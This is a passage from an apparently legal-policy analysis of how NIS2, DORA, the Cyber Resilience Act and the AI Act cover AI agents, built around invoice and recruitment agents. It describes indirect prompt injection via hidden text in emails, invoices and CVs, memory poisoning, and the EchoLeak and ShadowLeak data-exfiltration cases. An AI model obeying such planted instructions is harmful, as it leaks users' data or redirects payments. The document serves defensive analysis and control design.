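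Changes to the model are a particular problem because an AI developer can replace it with a version that reads invoices differently while the distributor's own software stays the same. The regulation requires companies to analyse the risks of changes to suppliers' products and to test changes to their own systems before using them. The distributor can only do that if it knows about the new version in advance. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend monitoring suppliers' release notes, but a contract requiring the developer to give notice would be safer.

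Contracts don't cover everyone whose code or text an agent uses. A developer may add a free, open-source PDF converter, and according to Moulinos and Theocharidou, its volunteer maintainers are generally not direct suppliers. They recommend making the commercial supplier assess its open-source components instead. They also advise companies to block all software except listed programs. Applied to an agent's tools, this advice would stop the agent from adding an unlisted tool during a task. It is probably the guidance's best control against malicious tools, although a listed tool could still become malicious.

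The same limit applies to the invoices. The distributor can require its cable supplier to report a hacked mailbox, but it has no contract with a stranger who writes to the invoice address.

### Logs and tests

The regulation lists events that companies should log where appropriate, including logins, access to applications, network traffic and changes to critical settings. After a wrong payment, these logs would show that the payment agent opened the banking system at 10:02. The list doesn't include the email that the mail agent read, the message it passed on or the stored note that influenced the result. A careful company could record all of these under the regulation's general duty to log activity to detect incidents, but an inspector would have trouble insisting on it.

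Moulinos and Theocharidou give examples of events that might set off an alarm: three locked accounts within 15 minutes, two ordinary users gaining administrator rights within 24 hours, or a 50% jump in network traffic. A payment agent that follows a hidden instruction would trigger none of these alarms, because it logs in correctly, needs no new rights and sends one short request to the bank. Their suggestion to look for unusual behaviour is more promising, for example with an alert when an agent pays an account for the first time. Mishcon de Reya adds that monitoring should be able to tell agents' activity from people's, which is much easier when every agent has its own account.

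The regulation requires a documented testing method, a record of the results and action on critical findings. The preamble mentions simulated break-ins, scans for known vulnerabilities and checks of settings. The company decides what to test based on its own risk assessment. The distributor's tests can therefore leave out hidden instructions and still follow its plan if nobody thought of them during the assessment. If the assessment does include them, the mail agent is an obvious thing to test.

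The distributor could easily test the mail agent by sending it 200 invoices, hiding instructions in half of them and counting how many lead to a payment. It would have to repeat the test, since a language model can respond differently to the same text. A vulnerability scan wouldn't find the problem, because it looks for known flaws in software.

### Controls built for people

The regulation's preamble discusses the risk that employees will misuse access they legitimately have. The remedies are background checks, awareness training and a disciplinary process. An AI agent can also do harm within the permissions it was granted, but none of these remedies works for agents. An agent has no criminal record for the distributor to check, and the prospect of dismissal doesn't deter it.

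**Multi-factor authentication** requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. The directive, as quoted in Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 21*, requires it only "where appropriate". The regulation applies it to users, which means people. For systems that can't support it, Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest that companies record an exception and take other measures. For the payment agent, that could be a key that expires after an hour and works from only one server, which protects well against a thief but not against a hidden instruction to the agent.

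In a periodic access review, a manager normally checks whether an employee has left or changed jobs, and the regulation tells companies to adjust access rights after organisational changes like these. An agent has no job to change, but its access can grow whenever a developer connects a new tool, and a yearly review might not catch this for months. A review after every change to an agent's tools would work better. The regulation does require companies to deactivate identities they no longer need, which at least deals with agents that staff have set up and forgotten.

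Staff training is the NIS2 requirement that most clearly fails to fit agents. Accounts staff learn to phone a supplier on a known number when an email announces new bank details. The distributor can put the same rule in the agent's instructions, but a hidden sentence may cause the agent to ignore it, so the payment software has to enforce the rule as well. People who work with the agents still need training, because an employee who approves 300 payments a day, nearly all correct, may soon stop reading them.

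### When a wrong payment is an incident

The directive defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of the services a system provides. Integrity means that data is accurate and nobody has improperly changed it. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and Moulinos and Theocharidou include errors and system failures among the types of incident a company should prepare for.

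Suppose the matching agent misreads an invoice for €8,400 as €84,000, records the larger amount in the ledger and approves it. The payment agent then pays €75,600 too much, with no attacker involved. One can argue that this is an incident because the ledger no longer matches the invoice, which compromises the integrity of processed data. The counter-argument is that every system worked and only authorised user accounts changed the records. Few companies would call the same typing mistake by a clerk a cybersecurity incident.

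The first reading fits the definition better, since the definition concerns what happened to the data, regardless of who or what caused it. The answer changes if the matching agent reads everything correctly but approves €84,000 for cable that never arrived, because nobody told it to check for a delivery. The records are accurate, and the bank followed an instruction from the distributor's own account. It's hard to point to any data or service that the event compromised, so this is probably not an incident, even though the distributor has lost more money. Harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions therefore falls partly outside the definition on which the directive's reporting duties depend.

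A hidden instruction that changes a supplier's bank details is a much clearer case, because an outsider has made the records false. The regulation requires companies to contain an incident, remove its cause and recover. The distributor would block the payment agent's account, then find and delete any false note in the agents' memory. Moulinos and Theocharidou warn that restoring a backup can bring back an infection, and recommend finding the first affected system before restoring. Their advice is about ordinary malware, but it applies equally to a backup of an agent's memory.

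### From 24 hours to one month

A company only has to report significant incidents. For the distributor, an incident is significant if it caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. A single overpayment of €75,600 probably wouldn't qualify at a company with 600 employees, though the national authority may disagree.

The European Commission's regulation sets firmer thresholds for digital providers. The financial threshold is a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Smaller incidents count together if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and add up to more than that amount. This rule suits agents because an agent that misreads one invoice format may misread every invoice in that format. If a large cloud company ran the same agents and made the €75,600 error seven times, it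 would lose €529,200 and have to report.

The clock starts when the company becomes aware of a significant incident. The Commission explains in the regulation that this means having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. Suppose an accountant at the cloud company notices the pattern on Thursday morning, and by 15:00 the security team is reasonably certain. Article 23 of the directive then sets three deadlines:

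- **Within 24 hours**, by Friday at 15:00, the company sends an early warning. Where relevant, it indicates whether it suspects a malicious act or expects effects in other countries.
- **Within 72 hours** of becoming aware, by Sunday at 15:00, it submits a fuller notification with a first assessment of how severe the incident is.
- **Within one month** of that notification, it submits a final report, which includes the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead.

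A company can easily give the early warning for an incident involving agents, since it can say that it doesn't yet suspect an attack. It may struggle to establish the root cause, even in a month, if its logs contain the payment agent's logins but not the messages that led to the payments.

### Banks and insurers

Financial firms mostly follow a different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A sector-specific law applies in place of NIS2 where its requirements are at least equivalent. DORA covers mostly the same topics as NIS2, including risk management, suppliers, testing and incidents. Its incident reporting also has three stages, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) calls the initial notification, intermediate report and final report.

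DORA's detailed rules are stricter about attribution in one respect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out how financial firms must manage risks to their systems. Its access rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 21*, require firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and keep users identifiable for their actions "at all times". A bank with three invoice agents would have good reason to give each one its own account, though separate accounts alone would not explain why an agent made a payment.

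The law firm Mishcon de Reya names DORA among the laws to consider when a regulated financial firm uses an agent for credit or trading. As for other sectors, it recommends credentials that work only for a specific action, a record of every tool connection and its outcome, and human approval where the consequences are serious. These measures would do more than a separate account alone to help a bank explain a wrong payment, and the bank can adopt them without waiting for a rule about agents.

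## The Cyber Resilience Act: agents as products

The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on companies that sell digital products, whoever their customers are, whereas NIS2 applies to organisations that run agents, and only in certain sectors. A furniture chain with no duties under NIS2 can still benefit from the Act when it buys an agent, because the seller has to make the agent secure and fix its flaws for years afterwards.

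The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its obligations do not apply until 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's overview. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026.

### Installed, connected and hosted agents

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", which it defines as "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions" (Springlex, 2024). Remote processing counts only if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the remote processing.

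Suppose a software company offers to supply the three invoice agents that the electricity distributor in the NIS2 example wants. The company could deliver them in several ways.

| How the distributor gets its agents | Does the Act cover them? |
|---|---|
| It installs them on its own server, language model included | Yes |
| It installs a program that sends invoices to the software company's servers for processing | Yes, and those servers too |
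| It installs a program that sends invoices to another company's language model | The program, yes; the model, probably not |
| It logs in to a website where the agents run | No |
| Its own programmers build them for its own use | No, because nobody supplies a product |

The Commission's guidance of July 2026 draws the same line between installed and hosted software. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the guidance as requiring the user to obtain the software and operate it on a system on the user's side. A phone app qualifies, but a web application that the user merely accesses does not.

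The third row is the least certain. An AI developer that rents one model to thousands of customers has not designed it under the software company's responsibility, so the model doesn't seem to meet the first condition for remote processing. The software company would still have to consider the model in its risk assessment, since the agent can't work without it. But the company may know little about how the developer trained the model or when the developer will change it.

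The law's protection therefore depends on how the agent is delivered. The Act covers an agent that the distributor installs, but not the same agent, with the same weakness, when the distributor opens it in a browser. This distinction has some logic, because cloud companies have duties under NIS2, but those duties concern how the provider manages its own risks and don't require the agent itself to have particular security properties.

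### What the manufacturer has to build

Annex I of the Act lists the essential requirements. Several of them fit agents better than anything in NIS2 does, at least on paper.

The product must protect stored data, commands and settings against manipulation the user has not authorised. This requirement covers memory poisoning, though the Act never uses the term. An example is a hidden sentence that makes the invoice agent save a false note about a supplier's bank account.

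The manufacturer must also control access, limit the product's attack surface (the points where an outsider can reach it) and reduce the damage an incident can do. For the invoice agents, this could mean that the mail agent cannot open web links and that the payment software refuses any bank account an employee has not confirmed. The product must record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, though the user may switch the recording off. Records that include the message that prompted each payment would help with lost attribution.

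A second part of the annex covers the period after the sale. The manufacturer must list the product's components, test it regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely. These duties last for the support period, which is at least five years unless people will use the product for less time, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The component list can't include a tool that the agent finds and connects during a task.

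Most of these requirements depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) points out that this includes even the strictest-sounding one, that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The annex specifies results but not methods, so it does badly on the third question of the coverage test: two inspectors could disagree about whether an agent's attack surface is small enough.

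The Act can also leave a group of agents unassessed as a whole. If the distributor buys its mail agent from one company and its payment agent from another, then connects them, each manufacturer has to assess only its own product. The distributor doesn't have to assess the pair either, because it doesn't sell the result and so isn't a manufacturer. The Act does require a product to minimise its negative effects on the availability of services that other devices and networks provide. This would cover a mail agent that floods the payment agent with requests until the payment agent stops working, but not one that passes on a single false approval, because the services remain available.

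### Reporting since 11 September 2026

A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting its product's security to its national incident response team and ENISA, through a platform that ENISA runs. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before September, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, so it applies to an agent sold in 2025.

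The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or another measure that reduces the risk becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

"Aware" means roughly what it does under NIS2. Cyberresilienceact.eu warns that the platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own evidence of when the reporting period began.

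This could be harder with agents than with ordinary software, because when a hidden sentence causes an agent to make a payment, the customer may think the agent made a mistake. The manufacturer has no evidence of a malicious actor until someone finds the sentence.

### EchoLeak and the definition of a vulnerability

Whether any of these duties covers indirect prompt injection depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The best-known test case is a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

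*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack as a combination of four conditions. An outsider could email an employee, Copilot could read that email along with the organisation's other content, the model followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and the software could send a request to an outside address, for instance to display something. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot gathered data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in such a request, where an attacker could read it.

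The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. According to both records, an attacker could exploit it without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

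Whether the Act would have applied is a hypothetical question, because the discovery came before any of its duties took effect. The first difficulty is scope. Copilot used inside an installed copy of Word is arguably part of that product's remote processing, because Microsoft designed both parts and one of Word's functions would stop without the servers. Copilot used only through a browser is a hosted service, although the leak would be the same.

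If Copilot is in scope, the definition of a vulnerability fits well. The adopted text of the Council of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require a programming error, and "susceptibility" is broad enough to include a useful trait that outsiders can abuse. It can therefore apply even if the model worked as designed, since its purpose is to follow text.

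The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions. EchoLeak qualifies, because the attack worked without an account or a click. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is evidence of a real attack, and there was none for EchoLeak. Under the Act, Microsoft would therefore have had to fix EchoLeak but not report it.

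A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker by including it in a web address the agent visited. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have seen no sign of it on its network. So the provider of a purely hosted agent is sometimes the only party able to notice an attack, but it has no reporting duty under the Act.

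Errors without an attacker fit the definition less well. An agent that misreads €8,400 as €84,000 has a weakness. The Act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from the Cybersecurity Act, and it includes any potential event that could damage a system or harm its users, so a confusing invoice might just count. But "exploit" suggests that somebody uses the weakness, and both narrower definitions mention an adversary or a malicious actor. Harm that an agent causes within its granted permissions is therefore mostly outside these provisions unless an outsider can trigger it on purpose.

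### A weakness that no patch removes

Microsoft's fix closed one route from an email to an attacker's server. It did not remove the model's general tendency to follow instructions in text, and Copilot's history suggests that this matters. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and made Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link that carried the data in invisible characters. After that July fix, Aim Security found a route that needed no click.

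It is unclear how the Act would treat the underlying readiness. If the readiness counts as a vulnerability, every agent built on a current language model goes on sale with a known exploitable vulnerability. Taken literally, the first requirement in Annex I would then keep any agent that reads strangers' emails off the market, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

It is more workable to treat each complete route as a vulnerability, and the model's readiness to follow hidden instructions as a risk to manage. The definition of "exploitable" supports this reading, because an adversary can't use that readiness effectively under practical conditions if the model has no access to anything valuable or no way to send it out. A manufacturer can therefore make the weakness much less exploitable without eliminating it. For the invoice agents, the payment software does this by rejecting unconfirmed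 bank accounts, however easily a PDF misleads the model. How often hidden instructions still succeed in tests would be relevant evidence in assessing the remaining risk.

A drawback of the workable reading is that it lets the manufacturer decide which routes to look for. EchoLeak combined features that were each ordinary, so a company that checks features one by one may find nothing wrong. The Act doesn't specify how many combinations to test or what failure rate is acceptable.

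The Commission's advice on delayed fixes doesn't settle the matter either. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a manufacturer that discovers an exploitable vulnerability just before a release may weigh its severity against a genuine reason for a short delay, such as a slightly later version that will also fix other flaws. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own. This is sensible for a bug that will be fixed in three weeks, but there is no later version to wait for that would fix a language model's readiness to follow text.

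The reporting deadlines work somewhat better for agents, because the final report can describe a measure that reduces the risk without removing it. For example, a company could report that it has stopped its agent from loading outside images. It is less clear whether a second attack through a different route would count as a new vulnerability or the same one. A manufacturer that treats all routes as one known problem might send authorities far fewer reports than a competitor that counts each route separately.

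Liability law may make manufacturers more cautious. Freshfields explains that, under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for a defect that a security update could have prevented, if the manufacturer could have supplied that update. This rule applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Lawyers will presumably dispute whether a manufacturer "could have supplied" an update when nobody knows how to fix the defect completely.

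### Does the Commission's guidance mention agents?

The Commission's guidance, published on 27 July 2026, covers scope, open-source software, support periods, risk assessment and reporting. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities and the bodies that assess products to rely on it to interpret the law consistently.

It also covers "substantial modification", a change after the sale that affects whether the product meets the essential requirements. A product changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment. If the software company replaces the language model in its mail agent with one that follows hidden instructions more readily, it has arguably made a substantial modification, even if the rest of the code stays the same. If an outside AI developer makes the same replacement on its own servers, the software company may not know that its product has changed.

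In a September press article, *The CRA’s Agent Blind Spot Goes Live Tomorrow*, Cohen (2026) made the stronger claim that the guidance "doesn't mention AI agents even once". The claim is unconfirmed and its source is weak. Forkast, which published the article, calls its writers "minds" and may well be machine-written. The article also gives the guidance's length as 67 pages, probably by confusing it with the 67 practical examples that cyberresilienceact.eu reports. Jones Day puts the length at more than 80 pages. The summaries from Freshfields and cyberresilienceact.eu don't describe any passage on agents, which is consistent with Cohen's claim but doesn't prove it, since summaries leave things out.

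Even if the claim is correct, the headline's "blind spot" overstates the problem. The Act covers software in general, so an installed agent is in scope whether or not the guidance mentions agents. An official example would still be useful in practice. Cohen asks whether an agent that misuses a smart lock has a vulnerability, and a manufacturer would have 24 hours to decide. The Commission can still issue further guidance. According to MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions*, participants are also drafting a separate text on how the Act fits with the AI Act.

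The Act's own text also contains almost nothing about AI. Mayoral-Vilches searched it and found that "artificial intelligence" appears only in references to the AI Act and "machine learning" doesn't appear at all. But one of the detailed rules under the Act mentions agents in its description of web browsers.

### Browsers with AI agents

A Commission regulation of November 2025 describes the categories of product that the Act treats as important, and its description of browsers includes "browsers with AI agent integration". These browsers can open pages, fill in forms and submit them for the user. At a March 2026 meeting of the web standards organisation W3C, a participant asked whether the browser category covered "agentic things", and a colleague answered by reading out the regulation's description, according to the minutes, W3C's *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN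 304-617* (2026).

EN 304 617 is the planned harmonised standard for browsers from ETSI, one of the European standards organisations. The final draft from August 2026, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), quotes the legal description in full, including the words about AI agents. The same clause later excludes browsers with AI agents from the standard's scope, which confirms reports of the exclusion.

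That clause gives no reason, but ETSI's April draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), does. Its annex on products with untreated risks explains that a harmonised standard should offer solutions within the generally acknowledged state of the art "and not in areas still rapidly evolving". The annex names two untreated risks: information may leak to and between websites, and the agent may do things the user didn't want. These are close to indirect prompt injection and harm within granted permissions.

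Browsers treat every web page as potentially hostile and isolate sites from one another, so a recipe page can't read a bank statement open in the next tab. An agent that works across tabs can read both. If the recipe page contains a hidden instruction, the agent may pass the bank details to another site, which the browser's ordinary code would never do. Meeting a standard for isolating sites therefore does little to show that such an agent is safe.

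The exclusion directly affects who may assess a browser's compliance with the Act. Manufacturers of most products may assess their own compliance, but browsers belong to "Class I" of the important products, where a manufacturer can generally do this only if it has applied a harmonised standard or a recognised equivalent. The European Commission says a particular benefit of standards for Class I products is that they could remove the obligation to have a third party carry out the assessment. Once the Commission cites EN 304 617 in the Official Journal, the standard could provide that benefit to makers of ordinary browsers, but not to makers of browsers with an AI agent.

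Users may benefit from this, since an independent body will probably examine the riskier product. But the examiner will have no agreed European list of tests for the agent, so one body might try 500 hidden instructions and another ten. ETSI's caution is understandable, because a standard that fixed today's defences could soon be out of date and would still give products a presumption of conformity. According to the April draft, though, manufacturers must still assess the risks of a use that the standard leaves out, and they will have to do so without its technical instructions.

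ETSI scheduled the enquiry and vote on the August draft for 10 August to 10 November 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no harmonised standard under the Act had been cited in the Official Journal by 27 July, so no product could benefit from the presumption at that point.

### Four assumptions and a reply

Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the security firm Alias Robotics, makes a broader case against the Act. He argues that it doesn't certify that a product is secure. It certifies that the manufacturer followed a process, and the process makes sense only on four assumptions:

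1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
3. Attacks are distinct events that somebody can detect.
4. Fixes keep pace with discoveries.

In his view, AI agents that search for flaws weaken the first assumption and invalidate the other three. For example, a security camera might pass every check in January with no known vulnerabilities. In February, someone could run a new AI agent against it and find a serious flaw for about $100. The camera would now be easy to attack, even though nobody had changed it and its certificate was still formally valid.

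His most striking evidence is a public dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities and the attacks that used them. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He acknowledges that the dataset contains only flaws that attackers exploited, around 1% of all published ones, and that most of the decline happened before AI agents could do this work. The figures support his claim that fixes often arrive too late, but they don't show that agents caused the decline.

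As a remedy, he proposes giving products AI defenders that test and protect them continuously. He reports that one such system cut attackers' success from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. This proposal calls for more caution because the results come from controlled evaluations by Alias Robotics, which sells the system.

The paper explicitly sets aside the security of AI agents as "a real question but not ours". The camera in its example contains no AI, and its argument would be the same without invoice agents. Its evidence concerns how quickly attackers find and use flaws in other products. It does not test whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction or whether the Act's definition of a vulnerability includes such behaviour.

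Some of the assumptions also look doubtful for agents as products, though for different reasons. The invoice agent's manufacturer can't list every sentence that might mislead it, and a successful fraud may look like normal work in the logs. The fourth assumption looks doubtful because the agent's underlying weakness has no complete fix, whereas the camera's fix comes late.

One objection to Mayoral-Vilches is that a law about processes can adapt. He accepts this for the first assumption: if AI finds 1,000 flaws instead of 20, the manufacturer can fix the most dangerous first and document why. But the objection applies more widely than he allows. Manufacturers must update their risk assessment during the support period, and they must correct, withdraw or recall a product if they have reason to believe it no longer meets the requirements. National authorities can also demand action on a product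 that complies with the Act but still presents a significant risk. The discovery in February would therefore create new work for the manufacturer, even though the camera is certified and hasn't changed.

He can fairly answer that new work doesn't help a customer attacked on the day of the disclosure. No process can guarantee a fix before the first attack. That is a strong argument for designs that limit the damage, which the Act already requires, but a weaker argument that the whole certification system has failed.

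The Act's adaptability helps with agents up to a point. A manufacturer that sells an email-reading agent in 2028 can't credibly leave hidden instructions out of its risk assessment, because EchoLeak has had a public identifier since 2025. The assessment will therefore cover the threat without any change to the law, but what the manufacturer must do about it is still open. One company might block every payment to a new account until an employee confirms it, while another might add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore suspicious text. Both could document their choice as a response to the risk, and an inspector would have no cited standard for deciding that the second is too weak.

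## The AI Act's security requirement and the standards written for it

Unlike NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act has a security rule written specifically for AI. This rule, Article 15, names several kinds of attack on AI, and European standards bodies are writing a technical standard to go with it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is strictest where AI could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Many of the agents that companies run fall outside Article 15.

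### Which agents have to be secure

The Act regulates "AI systems" and does not define agents. An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The invoice agent fits this definition because it runs on a server, chooses its own next step, works out what to do from a PDF, and moves money. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every part of the definition, and the European Commission also considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them.

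Article 15 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class in two ways. It can be part of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must already check under product safety law, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, including uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, creditworthiness, law enforcement, migration and justice. Nannini and colleagues stress that the classification depends on what an agent is for, not how it works.

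Suppose the electricity distributor buys a fourth agent, which reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails invitations to interviews. Recruitment is on the list, so this agent is high-risk. The three invoice agents are not high-risk, even though they may use the same language model and one of them has the bank login.

Working for an electricity company doesn't change their status, because the infrastructure category concerns AI used to manage and operate the infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also narrowed the related concept of a "safety component", which no longer includes AI intended solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience.

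Article 15 covers an agent that screens CVs but not one that pays invoices, which is odd from a security point of view because an attacker can target either by hiding a sentence in a document it reads. The distinction makes sense in a law about harm to people, since an unfair rejection affects someone's livelihood and a wrong payment mainly costs the company money. It is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether the law protects its own money.

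The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name. The distributor only uses the recruitment agent, so it is a "deployer" with lighter duties. But it can unintentionally become a provider, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the personnel department asks a general office assistant to rank a folder of CVs, the distributor may take on the Article 15 duty even though it wrote no code.

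None of this applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU gives the late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act.

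### The models underneath

The Act has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model can fall into this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

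Developers of these models must evaluate them, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, report incidents to the Commission's AI Office and take adequate cybersecurity measures. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. Under the code, developers should consider how people will use their models in agents.

The invoice agents benefit from this even though they aren't high-risk, because an agent is safer when its model is better at resisting hidden instructions. The benefit is limited because thousands of companies will connect the model to different systems, and the developer testing it can't know that one of them will give it a bank login, let alone restrict what that login can do.

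### What Article 15 covers

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting system vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Nannini and colleagues cite this duty as Article 15(4), but paragraph 4 covers errors and faults.

Paragraph 5 fits the hidden sentence in the CV well. The applicant is allowed to send a CV but not to instruct the agent, and "rank this candidate first" is an attempt to alter the agent's output. The paragraph does not require a programming error.

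The paragraph then lists attacks that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The list closely resembles the threats in ENISA's 2023 framework and has the same weakness when applied to agents. A hidden instruction could count as an input designed to cause a mistake, if obeying the wrong person counts as a mistake. Memory poisoning fits less well, because a false note in the agent's memory isn't training data. Still, a provider can't safely ignore either threat, since the list only gives examples of what the general duty includes.

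Paragraph 4 deals with harm that occurs without an attacker. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in particular those arising from contact with people or other systems. This covers a recruitment agent that misreads eight years of experience as three, or one that receives a wrong date from the calendar program.

The same paragraph requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. For example, the agent might reject two applicants from one college, save a note that the college's graduates are weak, and then use its own note to reject a third. Saving notes may not count as learning, because the model itself stays the same, but the rule is meant to prevent outcomes like the third rejection.

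Neither of the two paragraphs plainly covers harm that an insider causes within granted permissions. Suppose a recruiter with full access tells the agent to delete the records of everyone it rejected last year. The recruiter isn't an unauthorised third party, and the agent makes no error, because it does exactly what the recruiter asked.

Article 15 also does badly on the third question of the coverage test, whether an outsider could check the control. It requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the article has no equivalent rule for resistance to attack. The distributor will therefore learn how often the recruitment agent ranks honest CVs correctly, but may not learn how often a hidden sentence causes a wrong ranking. *Robustness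 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the parallel duties for models with systemic risk.

### The confused deputy

How a provider could counter hidden instructions depends on why they work. These instructions are an example of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models.

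The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers share. The compiler has permission to write to the folder that contains the customers' bills because it records its own use there. Customers have no access to that folder, but they can tell the compiler where to save its output. When one customer gives the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites the bills. The computer allows this because it checks whether the compiler can write to the folder, but not on whose behalf it is writing.

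Like the compiler, an agent has access that strangers lack and acts on text that strangers supply. Programmers can fix the compiler by making it use the customer's permissions whenever it handles the customer's file. This works because the compiler can always identify which words came from the customer. A language model can't do this reliably, because all its text arrives in one stream.

The usual answer is to leave the decision about permissions to ordinary software outside the model. Take an agent that summarises a manager's email every morning. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European security standard uses such an agent as an example, and that it needs only the right to read email, not to send or delete it. There are three places to put that limit:

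1. **In the agent's instructions.** The provider tells the model never to send or delete email. A hidden sentence in an email may persuade the model to do it anyway.
2. **In the software around the model.** The provider leaves out the functions for sending and deleting. The model can still ask for them, but nothing happens. The protection disappears if a developer later adds a "reply" button to the product.
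3. **In the mail server.** The agent's login lets it read messages and nothing else. The server refuses every other request, whatever the model asks for and whatever functions the software contains.

The third version also passes the third question of the coverage test, because an inspector can check it without knowing anything about the model. The inspector can log in with the agent's credentials, try to send a message and see whether the server refuses.

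Suppose an attacker emails the manager, and the message contains hidden instructions that the model follows. The table shows what a read-only login prevents.

| What the attacker wants the agent to do | Does the read-only login prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Forward last month's email to an outsider | Yes |
| Delete a fraud warning from the bank | Yes |
| Email colleagues in the manager's name | Yes |
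| Leave the fraud warning out of the summary | No |
| Report that a supplier has changed its bank account | No |
| Put private data into a web address that the summary loads | No |
| Save a false note that affects later summaries | No, if the agent has its own memory |

The read-only login is well worth having because it prevents the first three, which are the most damaging things an email agent could do unnoticed. The others remain possible because they require only what the agent needs for its job, which is access to the mailbox and the ability to write text for the manager.

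Some of these remaining harms have technical remedies. EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot flaw, allowed data to be sent out through a web address, and a read-only login would not have stopped it. Displaying summaries as plain text and loading nothing from outside would block that route. The provider could also leave out the agent's memory, or let the agent read only the past day's messages so that there is less to leak.

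No permission setting prevents a misleading summary. The attack then succeeds only if the manager believes the new account number and makes the payment. The manager can phone the supplier first, but may not bother after getting used to accurate summaries.

Some jobs also can't be done with read-only access. A payment agent has to pay, and the recruitment agent has to send invitations. For these agents, the outside software has to set conditions on an action instead of forbidding it. It could let the recruitment agent email only applicants, using a fixed template. A hidden sentence in a CV could still get an applicant an undeserved interview, but it couldn't make the agent send the other applicants' CVs to a stranger.

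### Three standards with different legal force

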